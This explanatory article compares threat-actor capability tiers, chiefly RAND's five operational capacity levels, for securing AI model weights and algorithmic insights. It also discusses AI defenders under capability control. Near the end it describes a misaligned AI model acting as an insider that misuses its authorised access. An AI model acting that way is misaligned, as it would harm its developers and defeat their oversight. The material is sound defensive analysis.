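# Threat-actor capability tiers and the rating of AI defenders against them

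## What is a capability tier, and why match a defence to one?

A capability tier is a class of attackers, or of attacks, with similar skill, money, time, access and infrastructure. Security planners use tiers to specify which attackers a defence must stop. The tiers usually run from amateurs at the bottom, through criminal groups and disloyal employees, to the most ambitious programmes of leading states. In the 2000s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, published tiers for the owners of power grids and other utilities. RAND, a research organisation, has more recently applied the idea to companies that build advanced AI.

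Suppose one of those companies has trained a large model and keeps it on its own servers. A thief would want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words, so a thief who stole the weights could use the model without paying the much larger cost of training it.

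The defence a firm needs depends on who is attacking it. An amateur with a free week can run downloaded tools against thousands of firms at once, hoping that one has left a known flaw open. Prompt software updates and a second step at login will usually be enough to stop this. A ransomware group, criminals who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, can spend months on one firm, find out who administers the servers and write that person a convincing email. A state intelligence service can do all of this and can also bypass the login screen altogether. *Who is the Opponent?*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes American agencies intercepting routers on their way to foreign buyers, adding surveillance implants and resealing the boxes, so that the customers installed the bugged routers themselves.

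Whether the company's system is secure depends on the attacker. The same servers are probably secure against the amateur and perhaps against the gang, but almost certainly not against the intelligence service, unless the company has done much more to protect them than most firms do. The company also cannot defend against everyone. Anderson grants that engineers can design some components, such as cryptography, to resist all reasonable adversaries, but holds that nobody can do this for a complex system that must also do useful work at a reasonable cost.

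### Actors, operations and routes

The usual name for the attacker is "threat actor". NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary as "an individual or a group posing a threat", and also, more broadly, as an instigator of risks with the capability to do harm. An AI system acting on its own can fit the broader definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating an AI model much like an untrusted insider, with access controls, logging and auditing, in case its aims differ from its developers'.

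Tiers sort actors mainly by capability (what they could do) rather than intent (what they want to do), though both affect how likely an attack is. Anderson sorts by motive instead, into governments, criminals, researchers who look for flaws, and people with personal reasons, such as stalkers. That helps a firm guess who might attack, but it helps less with deciding how strong to make the defence, since a spy and a thief with the same stolen password can get into the same systems. In *Categorizing Threat*, one of the Sandia reports, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) similarly complained that analysts of their day dwelt on political and social motives and neglected the objective characteristics that show which attacks an adversary can carry out.

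Capability and intent are harder to separate than this suggests. Duggan and colleagues themselves count commitment towards a group's level, including whether its members will risk prison or death. RAND asked experts how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker, and told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to carry it out given the cost and risk. Counting willingness seems reasonable, because an attacker gains little from an ability it would never use.

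RAND's five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, classify operations by the resources behind them, so a single actor can appear at several levels. A skilled hacking group may scan the whole internet for easy victims one day and begin a long campaign against one bank the next. States also ration their effort. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which can't all have had top priority. "Could we keep out China?" is therefore a poor question for a company to ask, because how much China would put into a particular theft matters as much as how much it could. Intent helps decide which tier of operation the company faces.

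An attack vector is one route an attacker can take, such as stolen credentials or a bribed employee. RAND listed 38 for the theft of model weights, and real campaigns combine several. Anderson recounts how the British agency GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in 2010–11. It picked out three technical employees, took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn, and used their administrator privileges to put malware on dozens of servers, including the core routers. Strong passwords on the routers would have done little to stop this, because the attackers were using the privileges of authorised employees.

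Two kinds of attack are important in distinguishing the tiers. One uses a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Installing updates promptly is among the cheapest defences, but it does not stop a zero-day attack because no update exists for the flaw. The other comes from an insider, someone who uses legitimate access against the organisation. Danger does not always rise with budget, because an angry researcher with no money and little hacking skill may still get further than a well-funded gang. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, counts an employee who passes secrets to an outsider as acting without authorisation, whatever the employee's login permits.

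### Why not just list the enemies?

A defence built for a level of capability should cover new groups at that level as well as known ones. The alternative is to study each known enemy and build defences against its methods, but this is no help against a group nobody has heard of yet. According to Duggan and colleagues, the United States traditionally took this approach, which stopped working as the number of threats grew. They describe the result as chasing the "threat of the day".

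Tiers also help defenders prepare for attackers whose details are secret. Governments classify most of the detailed information about the strongest attackers, and most engineers who run power stations don't have access to it. An analyst with clearance can study a particular group and assign it to a tier without naming it. The engineer looks up the tier and learns roughly how many technical staff such an attacker has, how long it can prepare and what access it can obtain. The engineer can then work out which paths into the station are open to that attacker and close them, but has to trust that the analyst chose the right tier.

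Leaving out names also makes readers compare an adversary with the listed characteristics instead of relying on a general impression of it. Duggan (2005) made this point in *Generic Threat Profiles*, an earlier version of the scheme, which gives six categories and deliberately no example groups. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, complain that many models of cyber threats are little more than lists of labels such as hackers, organised crime and nation states. "Nation state" is an especially bad label because governments differ enormously in what they can do. RAND does give its levels descriptive titles, but tells readers to treat them as examples and rely on the definition underneath.

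Another argument for fixed levels applies to AI companies, because a stolen model could harm people who have no connection with the company. General security frameworks have tended to drop fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But if two AI developers both promise "robust security", and one means security against a ransomware gang while the other means security against a hostile intelligence service, outsiders can't tell from the promise how well protected they are. Several developers have published policies that tie a model's security to the danger it poses, and a regulator who wants to discuss such a policy needs a scale that both sides understand the same way.

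### What a tier leaves out

Attackers vary continuously, so whoever defines the tiers has to decide where to draw the boundaries. Duggan admits that there was "no specific reason" for choosing six categories; more would have made the table unwieldy and fewer would have blurred the differences. Some attackers will fall between two levels or match neither well. Mateski and colleagues advise putting such a group in the level whose profile it most resembles.

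A tier describes an attacker's ability, which only partly determines whether an attack succeeds. Mateski and colleagues note that the weakest attacker in their scheme may reach the same objective as the strongest through an unprotected flaw, good timing or luck. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several routes feasible even for the lowest tier, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and tricking employees, all of which rely on the defender's mistakes. If a company prepares for foreign spies but leaves a password in a public file, its defence does not match any tier, because even the weakest attackers could get in.

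The number of attempts also matters. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds with a given kind of attack, and the report warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each operation has probability *p* of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if a hypothetical defence stops 98% of operations at some tier, the chance of at least one break-in over 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This figure is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent: attackers learn from failures and defenders repair what they notice. Still, a defence that stops most operations at a tier may be breached by repeated attempts, particularly in the lower tiers, where attempts cost little money.

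### The conditional question

Capability tiers let a planner replace the question "is it secure?" with one that can be answered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what security an organisation would probably need if it wants to protect asset X from an adversary of capability Y, or if others expect it to. The answer doesn't depend on whether X deserves protection or whether such an adversary will ever attack. Two people can disagree about whether a foreign government is targeting a company's model and still agree on what keeping that government out would involve.

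The asset matters as much as the adversary. The 2026 report concerns algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which can leak in ways that weights don't. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded machines. An insight may be short enough to pass on in a brief conversation at a party. A company therefore needs different precautions against the same adversary, and may reasonably choose a different tier to defend against for each asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights against the fourth of RAND's five tiers and its insights only against the second, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

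A rating is a claim that a stated defence in an actual system will probably stop operations of a stated tier, together with the evidence for that claim. Without the evidence, the claim is only a goal. Ratings also become outdated. Anderson tells engineers to ask how certain they are about an adversary's capabilities, and how those might change over the system's lifetime.

### AI among the defenders

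Part of the defence may be an AI defender, an AI system that helps to guard other systems, for instance by finding flaws, patching them or watching for intruders. An AI defender is capability-restricted if its developers have deliberately limited its skills, permissions or independence for safety, whether by changing its training or by controlling what it may do in use. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the general practice capability control and distinguish it from alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment leaves room for context, whereas capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone is actively trying to get around them.

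The reason for such limits is that an AI that can find the holes in a network may also be able to exploit them. Some researchers hope that a limited system could protect people from much more dangerous ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that another AI's planned action leads to harm, and reject the action if the risk is too high. They intend it to work even on powerful systems that act independently. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as an AI with no agency and no memory, which restricts its independence more than its knowledge. His nonprofit, LawZero, announced a formal safety case for a predictor with no goals of its own in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Showing that such a predictor is harmless would be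 valuable, but a harmless predictor could still fail to stop an attack.

Others doubt that a weakened defender can be effective. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need offensive skills because existing safeguards rely on assumptions about attackers' resources that become less reliable as AI agents improve and spread. A short forum essay, *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, goes further, claiming that a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, so weak AI can't defend against strong AI. The author concedes that the case is thinly argued and raises a good objection to it. Although a defender has to rule out every flaw while an attacker needs only one, the defender doesn't have to look for flaws one by one. Proving mathematically that software has certain properties rules out whole categories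 of flaw, and writing such proofs takes different skills from hacking.

This dispute is hard to settle in general terms, for the same reason that "is it secure?" was hard to answer. A restricted defender could be good enough against amateurs and criminal gangs but hopeless against a state, in which case both camps would be partly right. The defender's skill is also separate from the strength of the system around it. An AI that spots every software flaw will not stop an employee from taking a bribe, and a well-built system may hold even with a mediocre AI monitoring it. Anyone who proposes to rely on limited, safer AI for protection therefore has to say which system it would help to guard and which tier of operation that would be enough to stop.

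## How do RAND's five operational capacity levels define an attacker?

RAND (2024) defines each operational capacity level by describing an imaginary team, and the level covers operations about as capable as that team. Each description gives the team's size and skill, how long it works, its budget for the operation, and what it already has when it starts. OC2, for example, covers operations that could achieve roughly what one broadly skilled hacker could in several weeks with $10,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

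| Level and title | People | Time | Budget cap | Infrastructure at the start | Access and state support | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
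| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major | None | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC3: insider threats | An insider with much less expertise than the syndicate | Not given | Much less than the syndicate | Much less than the syndicate | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
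| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast | Legal cover, interception of communications and other state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | As OC4, plus access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

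Infrastructure is what the attackers have ready beforehand, such as servers to attack from and software left over from earlier jobs. Legal cover lets a state's hackers work without fear of arrest in their own country. The imaginary teams are only measures of capability. Three exceptional hackers, or one hacker whose software did most of the work, would count as OC3 if they could do what ten experienced professionals do.

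RAND drew up the levels in consultation with experts and does not explain how it chose each number, so the figures are best read as round estimates. They are probably least reliable for the highest levels. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about what those at OC4 and OC5 can do. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders can't check the definitions of the upper levels against a full list of cases.

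### One state at three levels

The levels classify operations, so one state can run attacks at several levels in the same year. In January, for example, an officer in a first-rate intelligence service might spend three weeks and a few thousand dollars scanning thousands of companies, including an AI developer, for a known flaw they haven't repaired. This is an OC2 operation despite the agency's skill, because RAND puts capable groups at OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low-priority.

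In March the same service assigns a hundred people to steal that developer's model weights and gives them a year and $10 million, which makes the operation OC4. RAND estimates that each of the top states can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. The service also runs an OC5 operation, a programme against a rival's nuclear weapons that has a thousand staff and is in its third year.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, gives some idea of the effort near the top of the scale. RAND cites press reports that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB stick, and that they attacked five of the plant's suppliers first. RAND does not assign Stuxnet a level, but few organisations could have done this for a single target.

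Rough budgeting shows why even rich states have to ration such operations. A hundred OC4 operations at the cap would cost $1 billion a year and occupy 10,000 people. That is about 27% of the $3.7 billion that the US Department of Defense allocated, at a minimum, to cyber operations in 2020. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, so its whole budget would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at the cap. A single OC5 operation spread over three years would cost about $333 million a year, or 42% to 83% of North Korea's alleged budget. These comparisons are loose, since much of a cyber budget goes on defence and few operations will spend up to their cap, but they fit RAND's view that OC5 operations are rare even for the most advanced states.

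People who use the scale often treat its levels as classes of actors rather than operations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the five levels as distinguishing between "adversary groups". Even at RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call OC1 "the least capable adversary class". Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft standard, written for a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to withstand the strongest states, repeats RAND's OC5 figures almost word for word and identifies the adversary as the "top-priority operations" of the most capable institutions.

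A developer that labels the whole state "OC5" may conclude that defence is hopeless and fail to prepare for the January scan, which ordinary updates would have stopped. Another developer might get through January unharmed and think it has held off a great power, but holding off one officer for three weeks is weak evidence about how it would fare against a hundred people in March.

### Ceilings, titles and awkward cases

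Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it. A state team at OC4 can therefore begin with a phishing email or an unpatched server, as an amateur would, and save its rarer tools for targets that need them. A defender preparing for OC4 also needs every defense that OC1 to OC3 call for.

RAND's scale combines funding, expertise, number of staff, existing access and infrastructure, but a real attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. Suppose a criminal gang has 60 skilled members and $8 million for a single theft. Its size and budget put it well past OC3, but it cannot order a telephone company to hand over a target's traffic. RAND advises readers to pick the level that best fits the operation they are worried about, then adjust the defence where the operation differs from that level. Against this gang, a company might want OC4 protection for its software and worry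 less about interception.

The definitions override the levels' titles, so classifying an attacker by title can also lead to errors. A crime syndicate can operate above OC3, even though the word "cybercrime" appears in that level's title. The SamSam ransomware had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. If they had put half of that into one attack, they would have spent nearly three times the OC3 cap, and the operation might have been closer to OC4. A spy agency that spends $5,000 on a quick attempt is working at OC2, whatever its reputation.

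RAND also calls the levels thresholds along a continuum. Each definition sets a ceiling, so an OC3 operation is one "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team of ten. A team of twelve with $1.2 million probably still belongs in OC3, given the word "roughly" and the advice about best fit, although a strict reading would put it in OC4 with teams of a hundred. An operation with 40 people and $4 million is far from both the OC3 and OC4 descriptions. A planner who has to choose should probably round up, because rounding down leaves the company with a defence designed for a much smaller team.

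### What do the budgets pay for?

From OC2 upwards, the number of people rises tenfold at each level, from 1 to 1,000, but the amount of work and money rises much less evenly. The table below measures work in person-years, where one person-year is one person working full-time for a year. RAND gives a duration of a year for OC4 but is vague about the other levels, so the table assumes one working week for OC1, five weeks for OC2, six months for OC3 and three years for OC5. It also assumes that a year has 50 working weeks and that everybody works full-time throughout.

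| Level | Assumed duration | Person-years | Budget cap | Dollars per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 week | 0.02 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| OC2 | 5 weeks | 0.1 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| OC3 (syndicate) | 6 months | 5 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 1 year | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 3 years | 3,000 | $1 billion | about $333,000 |

On these assumptions, the work grows 5-fold from OC1 to OC2, 50-fold to OC3, 20-fold to OC4 and 30-fold to OC5. The spending cap grows 10-fold, 100-fold, 10-fold and 100-fold over the same steps, so "one level higher" means something different at each point on the scale. Moving from OC1 to OC2 adds $9,000 to the cap, while moving from OC4 to OC5 adds $990 million.

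OC4 has less money per person-year than OC3 or OC5. It involves 20 times as much work as OC3 but only 10 times as much money, so the amount per person-year halves to $100,000. Changing the assumed length of the operations changes the size of this dip but doesn't easily remove it. An OC3 team would have $400,000 per person-year if its operation lasted three months, and about $133,000 if it lasted nine. OC3's figure would fall to $100,000 only if the operation lasted a full year, and OC5's only if it lasted ten years.

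OC4's $10 million budget isn't much for a hundred experienced people in fields ranging from hacking to espionage, particularly if it also has to cover equipment, travel, bribes and tools. RAND does not specify whether the budget includes the salaries of people an agency already employs. If it doesn't, an OC4 operation actually costs well over $10 million. If salaries are included, the budget seems tight for a rich country, though it would buy much more in a poorer one.

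According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform it affects. Four at the top price would use up the entire OC4 budget, leaving nothing to pay staff. Yet RAND expects OC4 attackers to have large numbers of zero-days, so they must already own most of them.

RAND explains that states build capabilities once and use them many times. Security analysts often estimate what an attack would cost from scratch, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking control of someone's Chrome browser. An agency that already has the tool can use it against another target for far less. RAND adds that large organisations have the most reason to invest in flaws in very widely used software, because those flaws will probably work against targets they haven't chosen yet.

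Suppose a state spends $2 million on such a flaw and uses it in 40 operations. The flaw then costs $50,000 per operation, or 0.5 per cent of the OC4 cap. Zero-days can last long enough for this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study in which an average of 6.9 years passed between a developer of attack tools finding a flaw and an outsider publicly disclosing it. However, every operation gives a defender another chance to notice the flaw and have it repaired.

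States can acquire access, as well as tools, before an operation begins. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. An operation twenty years into that arrangement could have used the access almost for free. RAND's description of OC5 includes "access developed over decades", which covers advantages of this kind. The $1 billion budget does not count them.

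The budget caps are therefore a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a particular system. If consultants tell a developer that building an attack on its servers from scratch would cost $20 million, the developer can't conclude that it is safe from OC4, because a state may have spent $19 million of that years ago for other reasons. A criminal gang also wouldn't become an OC4 attacker by raising $10 million, since it would still lack the stockpile and the legal protection. A defender can probably learn more about the step from OC3 to OC4 from the columns for infrastructure and state support than from the budget.

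### Why does an employee rank with a crime syndicate?

Insiders fit the scale least well. A disgruntled researcher working alone has no team, no stock of zero-days and perhaps no budget, and would belong near OC1 or OC2 if judged by resources. RAND puts insiders at OC3, next to groups of ten professionals with $1 million, while acknowledging that insiders have far fewer resources and much less expertise. OC3's title is also unusual because it names kinds of people, "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", while the other four titles name kinds of operation, such as "amateur attempts".

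RAND groups these attackers together because robust protection against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. A company preparing for OC3 has to adopt the measures for both. RAND therefore ranks insiders by the cost of defending against them and all other attackers by the resources behind the attack. This is defensible, since the levels are meant to help people choose defences, but it makes an insider's place depend on an estimate that could change. If a new product made it cheap to stop employees copying files, the same disgruntled researcher ought to move down the scale despite being no less capable.

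The scale puts unhappy employees at the same level as famous hacking syndicates, above OC2, though a company is far more likely to have an unhappy employee than to attract a syndicate. A company that prepares only for OC2 has therefore not prepared for deliberate theft by its own staff, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for such a company.

The OC3 definition includes only insiders who attempt an attack themselves. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to careless employees who mean no harm, but it covers them under the methods outsiders use, such as phishing or using exposed passwords.

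RAND's argument about cost works best for its own example, a senior member of the research team. If she decides on her own to steal the weights, prompt software updates won't stop her, because she has a valid login and knows where everything is. The weights would be better protected if few people had access to them, those people had to use software that limits copying, and sensitive actions required a second person's approval. These measures also hamper a criminal who has stolen her login, because the company's computers can't distinguish the criminal from her. RAND likewise notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who can pass for them.

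RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go with such measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps a few dozen or fewer, while others thought that unnecessary or unfeasible. The case for these measures is also weaker for algorithmic insights, because limits on copying files don't affect what a researcher remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that one knowledgeable employee can be enough for an insight to be stolen. Their main answer is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, which makes collaboration harder.

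Checks for grievances or extreme opinions won't flag a loyal engineer who helps an attacker only because he was threatened. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten to stab them. They can also persuade someone to copy one harmless-looking file, then threaten to report him for it. On RAND's five-point scale of feasibility, experts scored extortion at 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. If a gang is behind the threat, the engineer seems to belong at OC3. Limits on what any one person can do still work against him, since they don't depend on his motives.

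If a state is behind the attempt, the engineer has the same access but the operation is much stronger. The state can supply him with a zero-day for the one barrier his login doesn't get him past, and it can imprison his relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Under RAND's rule, this is an OC4 or OC5 operation, because the level depends on everything behind the attempt. The engineer may not know what kind of attacker he is working for. RAND notes that recruiters routinely lie about who they are and what they want, so a spy can pose as a criminal, a journalist or a campaigner for more openness. The company will find it even harder to tell, because it may see only an employee opening files he has permission to open.

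Of all insiders, a state-planted agent fits OC3 worst. The agent joins with a good CV, passes the interviews, and may work well for years before stealing anything. RAND's experts evidently did not consider this an OC3 attack, although the phrase "insider threats within the organization" literally covers it, because they scored placing candidates at 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. One of RAND's historical examples is Marcus Klingberg, who became deputy head of Israel's Institute for Biological Research and passed its work on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union.

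A state can also prepare in advance to plant an agent. Many organisations look for similar qualities in a candidate, so the state can train agents first and choose the employer later, with only small adjustments for each company.

Defending against a planted employee also takes measures beyond OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on measures designed for OC4, which use cryptography to separate projects so strictly that such an employee can reach only one of them. They admit that detecting the employee remains difficult. At OC5 they add government-style clearance for staff, which they call more direct but still imperfect. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting and monitoring, with interviews of referees and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. They leave open whether any private company can vet its staff well enough for OC5 without the government's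 help.

RAND's reason for putting insiders at OC3 therefore applies to people who act alone or for criminals, but not to people who act for a state. "Insider" describes an attacker's access, while the level should depend on who is behind the operation. The OC4 definition never mentions inside access, but every level includes the capacities of the ones below, so a company that wants to withstand OC4 has to assume that the hundred people outside may be getting help from a senior researcher inside.

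The insider may also be an AI model whose aims differ from its developers'. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* quotes a US government definition under which an insider uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. It argues that a misaligned model working inside a government agency could pose the same risk as human staff. RAND's description of insiders suits such a model badly, because it gives an insider at OC3 much less expertise than a crime syndicate. That is a fair assumption about most employees, but perhaps not about an AI that can write attack software as well as a professional. A model with a syndicate's skill and an employee's access would be more dangerous than either attacker RAND describes at OC3. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially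 with those against states, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

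## How do other schemes rank adversaries, and where do they disagree?

RAND ranks an operation by the people, time, money and access behind it. Other schemes rank attackers by the kind of flaw they can exploit or by their determination, or give several scores without combining them. The schemes mostly agree on the weakest and strongest attackers, but they can rank two attackers in between in opposite orders.

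### Known, new and planted flaws

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorts attackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The tiers are based on what attackers can do with flaws in software and hardware. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly use flaws that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones (zero-days). Those in Tiers V and VI can create flaws in well-protected systems, for example by tampering with a product during its design, manufacture or delivery.

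Smaller differences separate the tiers within each pair. A Tier I attacker runs other people's code, while a Tier II attacker can write some tools. Tier IV differs from Tier III mostly in scale. Its teams are larger and organised, and may work for criminals or a state. A Tier VI state adds spies, bribery and blackmail to the tampering of Tier V, and can run many such operations at once. The Board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top pair.

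One of the Board's examples of a created flaw is a Soviet operation that the Americans named Project GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, 16 doctored IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a bar inside each one with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The United States found out only because a partner intelligence service tipped it off.

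Dividing attackers this way helps a defender see which defences can work. The Defense Science Board thinks a well-run defence can stop Tiers I and II, because updates repair the known flaws they use. Tiers III and IV use zero-days, so the defender also has to limit the damage after a break-in. The Board considers a full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible and wants to deter those attackers with the threat of retaliation. That advice is of little use to a private company, which can't retaliate against a state.

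The scheme works less well when attackers exploit people. The Board puts emails with malicious code from unknown senders in Tier I, and emails that impersonate someone the victim knows in Tier II. A convincing message that appears to come from the boss may get an attacker into a company whose software has no known flaws. Tier II is also hard to place. The Board's summary groups it with Tier I because attackers in both use known flaws, but a later chapter describes the lowest class as people who rely on others for their code, which seems to put Tier II with Tier III.

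The Defense Science Board ranks actors, whereas RAND ranks operations. The Board expects even a Tier VI state to use the simplest method that will work, so as to hide among ordinary attacks and keep its best techniques secret. If such a state ran a quick scan, the Board would still rank the state as Tier VI, while RAND would rank the scan as OC2. The schemes also differ at the top, where Tier VI is above Tier V largely because the state can run more operations at once, while OC5 is above OC4 because more goes into a single operation.

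### Determination as well as resources

Sandia's generic threat matrix, which Duggan and colleagues published for utility owners, has eight levels, with Level 1 the strongest. It scores commitment and resources separately. Commitment consists of intensity (how much the group will risk), stealth and time. Resources consist of technical staff, knowledge and access (the ability to get a member inside a restricted system). Knowledge has one score for computers and another, "kinetic", for physical attacks.

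| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
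| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

"Tens of tens" means several small groups that have only limited contact with one another.

The ranking won't suit every target. Level 2 ranks above Levels 3 and 4 but has less cyber knowledge than either. That order suits an owner who fears a bomb, but one who fears hackers might reasonably worry more about Level 3. Level 7 ranks below Level 6, despite having more people and time, because its members know less and have no better access.

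Duggan and colleagues say that no attribute inherently depends on another, but they add rules that tie the attributes together. One rule is that more technical staff necessarily brings greater intensity, knowledge and access. Their Level 7 breaks this rule, since it has more staff than Level 6 but less knowledge. Under another rule, nobody working alone or with a few others can be rated high for knowledge, because a high rating requires the ability to run training and research programmes. That may be a sensible test for an organisation, but it means a brilliant lone hacker can't score above medium for knowledge.

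Duggan scored funding in the 2005 version, but the 2007 matrix leaves it out of an attacker's level and treats it as a multiplier that can strengthen other attributes. One reason is that currencies change in value. Money can also be a drawback, because buying skills from outside makes a group easier to detect. The knowledge score excludes hired skill. RAND, by contrast, gives every level except insiders a budget cap in dollars.

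### Scales in technical standards

Mateski and colleagues compare Sandia's matrix with Cyber Prep, a method from the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. Cyber Prep rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly and persistently the attacker pursues one organisation). It therefore allows combinations that the matrix lacks, such as a highly capable attacker with little intent and no particular target.

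NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) uses the same three headings and rates each from very low to very high. Its glossary defines an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly and adapts to the defender's resistance, so the definition covers determination as well as ability. According to *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, the guide's sample list of adversary types includes trusted insiders, privileged insiders, established groups and nation states. These labels identify an attacker without indicating its strength.

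IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, defines four levels of protection by what each should withstand. According to a summary by ISAGCA, an industry alliance, the first level covers casual or accidental violations. The second covers deliberate attacks with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. The third covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial systems. The fourth raises the resources to "extended" and the motivation to high. The IEC, which publishes the standards, says each level corresponds to a required set of countermeasures. The standards abbreviate the levels as SL1 to SL4. RAND uses the same abbreviations for its own levels of defence but defines them differently, so equipment that meets IEC's SL4 does not necessarily meet RAND's.

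Terms such as "moderate resources" are vague, and manufacturers interpret them differently. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* puts cybercrime at SL2, alongside the resources of an isolated individual. The help pages of PLCnext, an industrial automation platform, put experts who develop targeted attacks for profit at SL3. A factory owner worried about ransomware could therefore follow Schneider's reading and buy SL2 protection, which is one level too low under PLCnext's.

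STIX 2.1 is a standard language for exchanging information about threats. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists STIX's twelve types of attacker (such as "criminal"), seven roles (such as "malware author") and seven grades of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". Two companies can use these terms to describe the same group consistently, but the terms are mainly labels, and a company would still have to work out which defences a "strategic" attacker calls for.

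### Six scores and no total

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes describing each attacker with six scores instead of a single tier. The scheme is for AI developers who test whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing products | Redefines what people think possible |
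| Prior domain knowledge (for example, of hacking) | None relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more that preserves its knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

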